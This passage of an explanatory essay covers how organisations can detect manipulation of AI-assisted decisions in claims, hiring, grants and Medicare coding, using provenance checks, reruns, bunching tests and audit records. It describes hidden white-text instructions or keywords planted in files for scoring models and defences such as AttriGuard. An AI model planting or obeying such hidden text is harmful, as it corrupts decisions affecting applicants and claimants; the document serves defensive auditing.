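The general models could easily do worse on insurance claims, because some of their success came from clues outside the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post in 126 cases, Gemini's catch rate fell from 78% to 60%. Another model recognised a fake picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the fire. A model would have no such information about a stranger's kitchen. Most detectors also missed small local edits, even when they correctly accepted the original photograph, and a claimant could add a crack to a bumper with just such an edit.

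Detectors can also mistake harmless processing for fraud. In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) paired manipulated photographs, whose backgrounds had been replaced, with authentic ones that had gone through the same processing, such as resizing or colour correction, without any change of content. They measured how often a detector scored a manipulated image higher than an authentic one (guessing gives 50%). Without further training, none of the seven detectors exceeded 74.5%, and one flagged most of the authentic images that had passed through part of an AI image generator. Training on similar examples raised the best detectors to about 95%, but local edits and pictures from some newer generators remained hard to detect. Such a detector could wrongly flag an honest claimant's photo because a phone app had tidied it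 up.

*Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) proposes protecting an image in advance so that later edits show up. An insurer could use this only if it controlled the image from the start, for example by having customers take photographs inside its own app. That would give good evidence of where the file came from, but a customer could still photograph old damage or somebody else's car.

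### Running the decision again without a passage

Once a reviewer has found a suspicious passage, they need to establish whether it affected the result. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses the simplest method, removing one passage at a time and measuring how the model's output changes. For example, if a résumé scores 82 with a hidden list of skills and 61 without it, and the cutoff for the shortlist is 70, then the list decided the outcome.

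The test has to allow for random variation. If a model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, which could easily hide an effect of 6 points. Averaging nine runs of each version reduces this to about 1.9 points. Removing one passage at a time can also miss a lie that appears twice in the file, because either copy may be enough to keep the score up.

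*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for AI agents based on a similar idea. Before an agent acts, the software runs the step again with a version of the outside text that keeps the facts but weakens anything that works as a command. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the software blocks it. No fixed attack succeeded, and adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for rival defences. The defence about doubled the amount of text the model had to process.

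This result doesn't apply to scoring a claim or a bid. He and colleagues exclude attacks that only change what a model writes, such as a biased review of a paper, and cases where the user has authorised the outside text to determine the action. An insurer wants a claim's contents to affect the decision, so removing a true receipt would change the result, as would removing a forged one. Rerunning the decision without a passage shows that the passage mattered, but the reviewer still has to find out whether it is true.

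### Checking facts at their source

An applicant who writes "ten years' experience" after working for five leaves nothing unusual in the file. To discover the lie, the employer has to ask someone who knows, such as the previous company. The employer should find the company's contact details independently, because a forged reference may include an accomplice's phone number. The employer should also ask for the employment dates instead of asking whether the reference is genuine, because the applicant may have altered one figure in a real letter.

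Provenance helps to decide which facts need this treatment. For each fact that matters, the organisation can record who wrote it and who could have changed it before the model read it. Payment-fraud systems already rely partly on information that a thief can't easily change. A thief with a stolen card controls the new purchase but not the customer's past transactions. Lunghi and colleagues explain that these systems combine many past transactions to see how the customer normally behaves.

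Checking every fact would be expensive, but only a few facts decide an outcome. If an employer shortlists 100 of 10,000 applicants and checks the two most important facts for each, it needs 200 checks instead of the 20,000 needed to do the same for every applicant. Rescoring an application with each fact removed in turn can show which two to check. However, applicants who lied have already pushed honest ones off the shortlist by the time the checks begin, so the employer should fill any places that open up from the original ranking.

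A failed check is weak evidence of a lie because companies close, shops lose records and foreign universities don't answer. If 1% of applicants lie about a fact and the employer can't confirm 5% of the true answers, only about one in six unconfirmed answers is false, even if every lie fails the check. Applicants should therefore have a chance to offer other evidence before the employer rejects them.

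The source of a record can also be the manipulator. At Göttingen, the hospital that treated the patients falsified their transplant records, and a doctor who upcodes may have written the notes to match the code. The table shows where each kind of manipulation leaves a trace and which check is most likely to expose it.

| Manipulation | Trace in the file | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions or hidden facts | Text that the page doesn't show | Compare the page with the extracted text |
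| Visible instruction to the model | Its wording | Have a person read the page |
| Edited or generated photograph | Sometimes, in the pixels | Get the original image or inspect the damage |
| Real photograph of older damage | Perhaps a date or a detail in the picture | Inspect the damage or find earlier photographs |
| False claim in plain type | None, unless it contradicts another part of the file | Ask the issuer, employer or official register |
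| False record from the source itself | Perhaps an inconsistency | Find a second source that the first doesn't control |
| True statements chosen to mislead | None | Get the complete record and look for what is missing |

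## Traces of manipulation across many decisions

A false claim written in ordinary visible text may leave no trace of manipulation in the file. If someone repeats the lie twenty times, the results can still form a pattern, because the liar wants the same outcome every time. The wrong decisions may all favour one side or involve the same repair shop. Their scores may barely clear a threshold, or the errors may begin soon after people learn how the scoring works.

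### Twenty extra errors

In the earlier example, a manipulator raised an insurer's wrong approvals from 200 to 220 in 10,000 claims. Even without manipulation and with a steady error rate of 2%, the number of wrong approvals would vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=14.$$

A total of 220 claims is about 1.4 standard deviations above normal, and chance alone would produce a total at least that high about once every twelve years. The 20 extra claims would be much more suspicious if they all came through one repair shop.

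| Claims examined | Wrong approvals expected | Wrong approvals found | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 220 | 8% |
| 100 from one shop, which sent all 20 false claims | 2 | 22 | Less than one in ten quadrillion |
| 100 from one of 20 shops, which sent one false claim each | 2 | 3 | 32% |
| 2,000 from those 20 shops together | 40 | 60 | 0.2% |

Chance isn't a credible explanation for 22 errors at one shop, but the cause could be a date format on the shop's invoices that the software misreads, rather than manipulation. If the manipulator spreads the claims over 20 shops, each has three errors in a year instead of the usual two, and about a third of honest shops have at least three.

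The signal returns if the insurer knows which 20 shops belong together, perhaps because they share an owner or a bank account. But the insurer has to choose the group for a reason other than the shops' error counts, because the worst 20 of 100 honest shops would have about 80 errors between them, more than the 60 in the table.

Governments already look for such links. Britain's SNAP platform combines records on contracts, grants and loans, and maps connections between companies, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. South Korea's competition authority screens about 60,000 procurement cases a year for collusion, using indicators such as bid prices and how often the same firms win. Over seven years, the system has led to fines worth nearly 40 times its maintenance cost, although that doesn't show how many of its alerts were wrong.

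### Testing a hundred shops

An insurer that tests every shop will find some honest ones that look suspicious. If it has 100 shops with 100 claims each, about five honest shops will have five or more errors in an ordinary year. A simple correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk of accusing any honest shop below 5%, the insurer should act only on results that an honest shop would produce less than 0.05% of the time, which here means nine or more errors.

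The correction makes concentrated errors only slightly harder to detect. If the insurer also tested handlers, doctors, bank accounts and towns, for a total of 10,000 tests of this size, the limit would rise only from nine errors to twelve. The shop with 22 errors would exceed either limit. But a manipulator who split 20 false claims evenly among four shops would bring each shop to about seven errors, which is below both limits.

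The calculation assumes that every shop's claims are equally hard to judge. A shop that mostly repairs hail damage might have an error rate of 6% without any manipulation, and it would then reach nine errors in about one year out of seven.

The insurer also has to know which approvals were wrong, and it can't learn this from its own records. At $100 a check, reinvestigating all 10,000 claims would cost $1 million. The insurer could instead check ten random claims from each shop, then check the rest from any shop with at least two errors. The shop with 22 wrong approvals has about a 70% chance of reaching the second stage, and one or two honest shops will probably reach it too. This takes about 1,200 checks and costs $120,000, assuming that each check reveals the truth. If checks missed some false claims, the insurer would be less likely to find the shop.

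### Mistakes that favour one side

An auditor can sometimes learn more from who gains from the errors than from how many there are. Suppose honest mistakes on repair bills are as likely to make the bill too high as too low. If a shop's bills contain 20 mistakes, 18 or more would favour the shop by chance only about once in 5,000 times.

Real errors often favor one side. The *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates overpayments to private Medicare insurers at 5.51% of spending in the 2025 fiscal year and underpayments at 0.57%. False diagnoses could cause this imbalance, but it could also arise because insurers have an incentive to get underpayments corrected and because a lost medical record can make a proper payment look too high.

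CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) says that its count of improper payments includes payments with too little information to judge and isn't a measure of fraud. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) cites $56.7 billion in improper payments across all of Medicare, and the same caution applies to that figure.

A change in measurement can also look like a change in behaviour. Between the 2021 and 2022 fiscal years, estimated underpayments to the private insurers fell from 3.55% to 0.49%, and the ratio of overpayments to underpayments rose from about two to ten. CMS says figures from before 2022 aren't comparable with later ones because its method changed. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that insurers had started cheating.

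### Crowding just above a threshold

When people know the score they need and can control it, many of them stop just past it, as the grant applicants did at 70. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, based a statistical test on this pattern. In his example, a doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug only to those in room A. If the patients find out, room A becomes crowded.

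The test compares how densely cases lie on either side of the threshold. It first draws a histogram with narrow bars, none of which crosses the threshold. It then fits a smooth line to the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to the nearest bars, and measures the gap between the two lines where they reach the threshold. If *f*<sup>+</sup> is the height just above and *f*<sup>−</sup> the height just below, the gap is

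$$\theta=\ln f^{+}-\ln f^{-}.$$

Without manipulation, *θ* should be close to zero. As a rough example, suppose 40 applicants score within two points of the pass mark, 30 above it and 10 below. Then *θ* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If each applicant were equally likely to land on either side, 30 or more would score above the mark only about once in 900 times. The smooth lines are needed because scores may become more or less common across that range even without manipulation.

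The test can miss manipulation that goes both ways. McCrary imagines teachers failing some pupils who narrowly passed, because summer school would help them, and passing an equal number who narrowly failed. The histogram stays smooth even though the teachers have changed many results. The test also works poorly when people can influence a score without controlling it exactly, because some will fall short and others will overshoot. Most claimants never see their score, so a sharp jump in an insurer's data would suggest that somebody with inside knowledge or a lot of practice was involved.

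A smooth histogram doesn't prove that there was no manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests for a jump at the cutoff, using data from 36 publications. In more than 44% of the tests, the data couldn't rule out an upward jump of 50%.

### Forty-five thousand people with the same score

In the 1990s, Colombia began giving poor families a score from 0 to 100, based on interviews about their housing, education, income and household. In towns and cities, families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, and local governments ran the interviews. The program used a fixed formula rather than AI, but the incentives were the same.

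*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. The government released the eligibility formula to local officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the gap grew until 2003. The gap was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were exchanging eligibility for votes.

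Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. Scores calculated from national household surveys, where nobody had a reason to cheat, were smooth at 47, whereas a change in the economy would have shown up there too. Officials also don't seem to have become better at finding poor families, because the balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods hardly changed.

They also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually falsified the answers and let the program produce the score. Checking that the program worked correctly would have found little wrong. But in four municipalities, the records contained whole-number scores that the formula couldn't have produced.

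A search for repeated answers found about 415,000 people whose records were almost identical to others from the same place and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about 50% of people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all scored 31, and their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker.

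A test for bunching at 47 would not have found those 45,000 people, because 31 is far from the threshold. The shared names gave investigators somewhere to start, but they don't show who ordered the false records. Many of the families may not have known about the records.

### When bunching is innocent

McCrary found a large jump at the passing threshold in US House of Representatives votes from 1857 to 2004, where measures passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by that margin. This can happen lawfully, because members can trade support and count votes beforehand, and measures that are likely to lose may never reach a vote. He found no jump in popular elections to the House, where controlling the result so precisely is much harder.

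Medicare used to pay nursing homes according to how much therapy a patient received, and the highest payment category began at 720 minutes a week. The share of patient assessments that recorded 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5% in fiscal year 2005 to 33% in fiscal year 2013, according to CMS (2014). Within the highest category, 65% of assessments recorded between 720 and 730 minutes (Eli's Rehab Report).

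This is strong evidence that the payment rule influenced the amount of therapy or the record of it. But therapists may actually have provided 720 minutes and stopped because the next minute earned nothing. The payment was correct if the patient needed that much therapy, but if the patient needed only 400 minutes, the nursing home may have billed for unnecessary care without recording a false number. *Skilled Nursing Facility Characteristics Associated With Financially Motivated Therapy* (2020) says the share of patients within ten minutes of a threshold can help separate financial motives from clinical ones. It also notes that intensive therapy has been linked to better outcomes, so removing the incentive, as Medicare did in October 2019, could harm some patients.

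Bunching can also come from people who retake a test until they pass, or from examiners who recheck only narrow failures. Before accusing anyone, an organisation should look at how its own procedures treat people near the threshold.

### Who would report more for the same patients?

Comparing insurers, hospitals or repair shops is unfair if they serve different people. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study how to rank organisations by their willingness to game a payment rule when nobody knows the true answers. In their model, insurer *p* chooses the share of its patients, *d*, that it reports as having a diagnosis:

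$$d_p=\arg\max_{d}\;\bigl[R(d)-\lambda_p\,c(d-d_p^{*})\bigr].$$

*R* is the payment, *d*<sub>p</sub>\* is the true share, and *c* is the cost of exaggerating. The number *λ*<sub>p</sub> measures how strongly the insurer avoids gaming, so a low value means it games a lot.

In one of their examples, 5% of the first insurer's patients have the illness and it reports 10%, while 12% of the second insurer's patients have it and that insurer reports about 14%. An auditor who goes by reported rates would investigate the second insurer, even though the first exaggerates by five percentage points and the second by less than two. The reported rate alone can't identify *λ*<sub>p</sub>, because a high rate can come from sick patients or heavy gaming.

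Chang and colleagues therefore ask what each insurer would have reported for the same patients. In the example, the first insurer would report 10% for its own patients, and the second only about 6.7% for those same patients. Nobody can observe the second number, but a statistical model can estimate it from how the second insurer coded similar people. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer that would report more for the same population is more willing to game. Repeating the comparison for every pair ranks the insurers by their willingness to game, but doesn't measure how much each one games.

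The assumptions are demanding. All insurers must face the same payment rule and the same basic costs of exaggeration, and the data must include everything that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and the diagnosis. Each kind of patient must have some chance of being with each insurer. Any remaining difference between insurers must come from gaming, so an insurer that finds more real illness through more thorough screening would wrongly appear to be gaming.

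### A good simulation and a weak field test

Chang and colleagues first simulated 20 organisations with 500 patients each, so they knew which five gamed most. When the organisations' patients differed considerably, auditing the top seven in the best causal ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method for finding unusual records caught 52%, and choosing seven at random would catch 35%.

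When patient populations differed most, ranking organisations by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random. When the populations were alike, the causal method lost its advantage and did slightly worse overall than the search for unusual records. The data were simulated to satisfy the method's causal assumptions, so these results show what it can do in favourable conditions.

The researchers tested their method on real records from 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. They treated each US state as one organisation and ranked the states by how readily their providers would diagnose uncomplicated diabetes in similar patients. Nobody knew the correct ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 facts about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers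 already suspected of more upcoding.

These correlations are weak support. The strongest was 0.29, with a *p* value of 0.036, and the other four had *p* values above 0.05. Even if none of the 104 facts had any connection with the ranking, we would expect about five to have *p* values below 0.05 by chance. The data also compare states, but individual providers decide how to code patients, and each state has both honest and dishonest providers. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that differences in the quality of care could explain the results.

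### Real illnesses have consequences

Much of the same team later tried to separate false diagnoses from real changes in health. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use the fact that a real illness affects what happens to a patient later, while a false code doesn't. Suppose an illness raises the risk of death within a year by 20 percentage points. If an insurer's patients with that code die only 15 points more often than similar patients without it, about a quarter of the codes are false:

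$$\text{share of false codes}=\frac{\text{true effect}-\text{apparent effect}}{\text{true effect}}=\frac{20-15}{20}=25\%.$$

The full method allows the effect to vary between patients. Zapzalka and colleagues applied it to people who had moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, using their earlier records to compare similar patients. The estimated share of false codes was significantly above zero for two diagnoses that earned insurers extra money, but not significantly different from zero for two of the tested diagnoses that earned them no extra money. When they compared five insurers on one of the diagnoses that paid extra, two had significantly positive estimates.

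The unpaid diagnoses make this a better test than the ranking of states, because a general fault in the method could easily have affected them too. But the method can overstate upcoding when an insurer looks harder and finds milder cases. Those patients are really ill but less likely to die, so the formula counts some true codes as false. The method also estimates only a rate across many patients, so it can't identify which codes are false.

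### No honest baseline

Providers in traditional Medicare may earn more by adding diagnoses, which is why Chang and colleagues had searched it for upcoding. Zapzalka and colleagues use it as their honest comparison, arguing that nobody there has a reason to misreport. If some of its codes are false, the illness will seem less deadly than it is, and their method will tend to underestimate false coding by private insurers.

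The baseline can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, Enache and Rose (2026) point out that traditional Medicare leaves some real illnesses unrecorded, which makes private insurers' coding look more inflated than it is. They estimate the rate of missing codes from conditions that should persist, then adjust the comparison for it. If 10% of patients with such a condition one year have no record of it the next, the estimated rate is about 10%. Their method also measures how early in a year new diagnoses appear, so it might reveal a change in coding sooner than an annual count would.

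Enache and Rose tested it only on simulated data, where it recovered the differences in upcoding they had built in. They had little choice, because researchers have no real patient records in which the false codes are labeled. Without such records, nobody can directly measure how often any of these methods flags an honest provider.

In the insurance example, if every repair shop cheats, there is no honest baseline to compare them with. Suppose each of the 100 shops gets 20 false claims approved each year. The average shop then has 22 wrong approvals per 100 claims, so a shop with 22 looks normal. Comparing shops finds only those that cheat more than the others, and it misses cheating that all of them do at the same rate.

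A change in the rule can sometimes provide another comparison. The government has introduced v28, a new formula for paying private Medicare insurers. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* reports that the extra coding that official adjustments didn't offset peaked at about 10% in 2022 and 2023, and is estimated at 4% for 2026. The fall suggests that payment influenced the coding. But insurers can learn a new formula too, and Georgetown CHIR argues that the fall doesn't mean v28 has solved upcoding.

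The best baseline may be data from before people knew what the system would reward, or from a survey whose answers bring respondents no benefit, like the household surveys in Colombia. An insurer could keep a sample of claims from before it introduces a new model and establish each claim's true outcome. The sample would become less useful as prices, customers and repair methods changed, so the insurer would have to keep checking a random sample of new claims.

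## What an audit can establish about one wrong decision

A pattern of errors can show that something is wrong with a repair shop's claims, but an appeal or a prosecution usually depends on a particular claim. An auditor must answer four questions to determine whether one decision resulted from targeted manipulation.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Why it may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision wrong? | The true facts and the organisation's own rules | Nobody can check the facts, or the rules leave room for judgement |
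| Did particular content cause it? | Repeated runs with and without that content | The supplier has changed the model, or nobody kept the input |
| Did someone put the content there on purpose? | The original file, its history, messages, other copies of the same text | An accident and a deception can leave identical files |
| Did that person stand to gain? | Payments, ownership, family and business links | The gain may be indirect |

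Accuracy and fairness audits usually answer only the first question. An accuracy audit compares a sample of decisions with the correct ones and counts how many differ, while a fairness audit compares error rates between groups. In the insurer example, a manipulator raised wrong approvals from 200 to 220. If the customers belong to two groups of equal size and the false claims come equally from both, each group's wrong approvals rise from 100 to 110. The fairness audit shows no gap between the groups before or after the manipulation, the accuracy audit shows only a slight fall in accuracy, and neither gives anyone a reason to examine the twenty additional approvals.

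Even an auditor who found every wrong decision couldn't assume an adversary had caused them, since the municipal assistant got something wrong in 39 of 200 honest files. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that both kinds can affect the model, its input or its training data. The auditor therefore has six types of explanation to consider for one bad result.

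### Nora's place on the shortlist

A company advertises an accounts job that requires payroll experience. Its screening model scores résumés out of 100, and the company interviews everyone who gets at least 70. Nora scores 74. At the interview she says she has never worked in payroll, and the recruiter, puzzled, looks at the text the software extracted from her résumé. It includes a line in tiny white letters that lists eight office skills, one of them payroll. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

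The auditor first applies the company's rule to the true facts. Nora's former employers confirm that she never ran payroll, so the decision was wrong. This was easy to establish because the advertised requirement could be checked. If the requirement had been "strong organisational skills", the auditor might not have been able to tell whether the decision was wrong, because there would be no agreed right answer to compare with the model's.

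To find out whether the hidden line caused the decision, the auditor needs the same version of the model, with the same prompt and settings. The model's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the auditor has it score the résumé 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. The scores average 73 with the line and 66 without it. The 7-point difference has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

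An average effect doesn't settle what happened in Nora's case, because she might have passed anyway. With these averages, the résumé reaches 70 in about 77% of runs with the line and 16% of runs without it. Out of 100 runs with the line, 77 pass, and at most 16 of those would have passed without it. At least 61 of the 77 therefore depended on the line:

$$\frac{0.77-0.16}{0.77}\approx 0.79.$$

The auditor can say there is at least a 79% probability that the line decided the outcome.

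The next step is to find out how the line got there. The file's properties list a résumé template, and a fresh copy contains the same eight skills in the same order and the same white letters, so the line came from the template. The designer seems to have left sample text behind a text box. Eleven other applicants used this template, and all eleven résumés have the line, including two from applicants for van-driving jobs. The skills section that Nora typed herself doesn't mention payroll.

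The template's sales page mentions only fonts and layout. If it had advertised hidden keywords, buying the template would have been evidence against the buyer. The auditor can't rule out that Nora noticed the line and kept quiet, but has no evidence that she did. The evidence would suggest a deliberate attempt if the line in Nora's file named the payroll software in this company's job advertisement and the template's line did not, because somebody must then have edited it for this job.

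Nora gained an interview, but she didn't knowingly plant the text. The designer put it there and gained nothing from this decision. The company has therefore found an ordinary error with an identifiable cause. It should take Nora off this shortlist if payroll experience matters, offer the interview to the next candidate and rescore the other eleven résumés. It has no grounds to bar her from future jobs.

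### The limit on any test

The auditor used the template to clear Nora. No analysis of her score alone could have cleared her. Statisticians can state this limit exactly.

Let *P<sub>E</sub>* describe how often ordinary error produces each possible piece of evidence, and let *P<sub>A</sub>* do the same for attacks. Any test amounts to a set *S* of findings that the auditor will treat as signs of an attack. The false-alarm rate is *P<sub>E</sub>(S)*, the share of ordinary errors that the test calls attacks. The miss rate is 1 − *P<sub>A</sub>(S)*, the share of attacks that it calls errors. Adding the two gives

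$$\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}=1-\bigl[P_A(S)-P_E(S)\bigr]\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P_E,P_A).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, across all sets of possible findings, between how often errors produce a finding in the set and how often attacks do. It is 0 when errors and attacks produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 when their evidence never overlaps.

The table gives invented figures for wrong approvals. The auditor in the upper part sees only the scores, while the auditor in the lower part has the original files.

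| Finding | Among ordinary errors | Among attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score just above the threshold | 40% | 55% |
| Score well above the threshold | 60% | 45% |
| | | |
| Hidden text written for this case | 1% | 50% |
| Hidden text from a public template | 4% | 2% |
| No hidden text | 95% | 48% |

With scores alone, the distance is 0.15, so the false alarm and miss rates add up to at least 85%. An auditor who is willing to accuse 5% of innocent people will miss at least 80% of attacks. With the files, the distance is 0.49. The best simple rule is to flag only hidden text written for the case, which gives 1% false alarms and 50% misses, a total of 51%, the minimum possible.

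If the distance is zero, the two rates add up to at least 100%, which is no better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to an AI model trained to recognise attacks. A manipulator who imitates ordinary errors is trying to bring the distance close to zero. An undetectable backdoor poses a slightly different difficulty, because two models may differ a great deal but no efficient test can tell them apart.

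More evidence can't reduce the distance, because the auditor can ignore it. Original files, logs and records of provenance can increase the distance, and so can a series of decisions. If one shop sent 20 wrongly approved claims and they all had the same kind of cause, the distance for the scores in the table would rise from 0.15 to about 0.5. This is why errors concentrated on one beneficiary are informative. If a person files only one false claim, the auditor has no series to examine. Real auditors are worse off than the formula suggests, because they have to guess the percentages in the table.

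### A signed record of each evaluation

Better records can be built into the system before any dispute. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to do this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. Such an agency wants to keep the model and the scoring guide secret so that applicants can't write to please them. But a rejected applicant has a fair interest in knowing that the agency used the model and guide it said it would. The design tries to satisfy both:

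1. When a proposal arrives, software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then strips out everything a reader can't see and computes a second hash from the cleaned text. It also screens for wording that resembles instructions, and lists anything suspicious in a report.
2. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or change. The processor signs a statement that identifies the model, scoring guide and prompt loaded there.
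3. Before the result leaves the sealed environment, software there signs it together with the hashes and an independent timestamp.
4. The agency stores the signed record in a log that reveals any later deletion or change. A panel of people sees the record and the original proposal, and makes the funding decision.

An outsider with this record can verify, without seeing the model or the guide, that the model, guide and prompt match the versions the agency committed to in advance, that the file is the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody altered the result after the model produced it.

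The outsider can't verify that the evaluation was any good, and Bicakci lists the reasons. An approved model can be badly calibrated or biased, and an approved guide can favour a certain style of proposal. The signatures are only as trustworthy as the processor maker's keys and software. The cleaning step can also miss new ways of hiding instructions.

Of the four audit questions, the record would help most with causation. If the software removed a hidden line before the model read the file, the line can't have caused the score, and Nora's auditor wouldn't have needed 40 runs. If the line got through, the record identifies the exact model version to test, provided the agency still has it. The record also helps a little with intent, because it shows whether the file in dispute is the one the applicant sent. But it doesn't show who wrote a passage or why, and a false statement in visible text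 would pass every step and still receive a valid signature.

Some gaps remain on the agency's side. An official could rerun the tool until a favourite wins and get a valid record each time, so the log has to include every run, and the official must be unable to leave any out. The cleaning takes place outside the sealed environment, so an auditor has to trust the agency's log for that step. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency alone maintains the list of approved versions, and would prefer an independent custodian. The proposed design has not been trialled.

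A simpler step agencies could take now is to save the prompts, the AI's output and the original files. A hash can't replace a file, because nobody can recover a lost document from its hash. In US bid protests, according to the National Law Review, agencies generally have to produce a record from the time of the evaluation, and protesters may challenge an award if the agency hasn't kept its prompts and AI-generated summaries.

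### Logs and robustness under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out this requirement but lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require a hiring system's log to contain the original résumé, the extracted text or the prompt. If the log recorded only the time and the score, Nora's auditor might have nothing to rerun.

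Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may set different ones. Six months would be far too short for some disputes. For example, Germany's transplant auditors mostly reviewed operations from several years earlier.

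The Act treats error and attack as separate problems. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the duty to make high-risk systems resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The same article's security rule, which activemind.legal reproduces, requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err, including measures to detect and respond to such attacks.

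A bidder who hides instructions in a tender would probably count as an unauthorised third party, but an insurer that moves its own threshold to avoid paying valid claims would not. An applicant who lies in ordinary, visible text arguably exploits no vulnerability in the system. Providers may have to detect attacks, but the article sets no standard of proof for deciding whether a particular wrong decision came from an attack or an error.

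These duties apply to only some of the four sectors. The table combines the list in *Annex III* of the Act with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Sector | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical triage | Yes, for emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for certain medical devices |
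| Insurance | Only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Public procurement | Not on the list | No date |

The insurance entry leaves out most of what a dishonest claimant or insurer would manipulate. In its draft guidelines, the Commission excludes car and home insurance, as well as software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay, though it accepts that the result may affect what customers get from their insurance. Public aid differs from procurement because *Annex III* covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that assessed applications for emergency social aid would therefore probably be covered, depending on what it did.

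Employers can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve every decision. The draft says that a system's classification depends on its purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. A tool that scores candidates on their skills and experience presumably does.

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

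A hiring system that a company starts using before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes its design after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An auditor who investigates a private employer's decision in 2029 may therefore find a system that never had to keep these logs.

### What fraud law asks instead

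A fraud prosecutor and an auditor have to answer different questions. Under the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The person must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading. The Act also covers representations submitted to a machine, whether or not a human is involved.

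The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to show that the system treated the lie as true, that the decision was wrong or that anyone received money, so all those reruns could be unnecessary. But the prosecutor does have to prove dishonesty, knowledge and intention beyond reasonable doubt, and a model's scores don't show what the applicant was thinking. An investigator would do better to look for messages, receipts for a hidden-text service, or different versions of the same lie written for different employers.

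This law may not cover a hidden command as clearly as a hidden skill. "Payroll" in a list of skills is a claim about the applicant that can be true or false. An instruction to rank somebody first isn't obviously a claim, although a lawyer could argue that submitting the file implies that the résumé is honest.

Some civil laws require less. The US False Claims Act covers false claims for government money, including Medicare bills. It applies to people who act knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth but not honest mistakes. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud, and it only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. A hospital could be liable if it kept billing the codes its software suggested after its own checks had shown that many were false, even if nobody had set out to cheat.

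### Accusing the wrong person

An insurer that has found 220 wrong approvals, 20 of them manipulated, may want to know which customers to accuse. If it uses the scores in the earlier table and flags everyone just above the threshold, it will flag 11 manipulators and 80 innocent customers, so only 12% of its accusations will be correct. If it has the original files and flags only customers whose files contain hidden text written for the case, it will flag 10 manipulators and 2 innocent customers, and 83% of its accusations will be correct.

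Whether 83% is good enough depends on the harm of a mistake. If a false accusation does *H* units of harm and a correct one does *B* units of good, accusing someone makes sense only when the probability of guilt is above

$$\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

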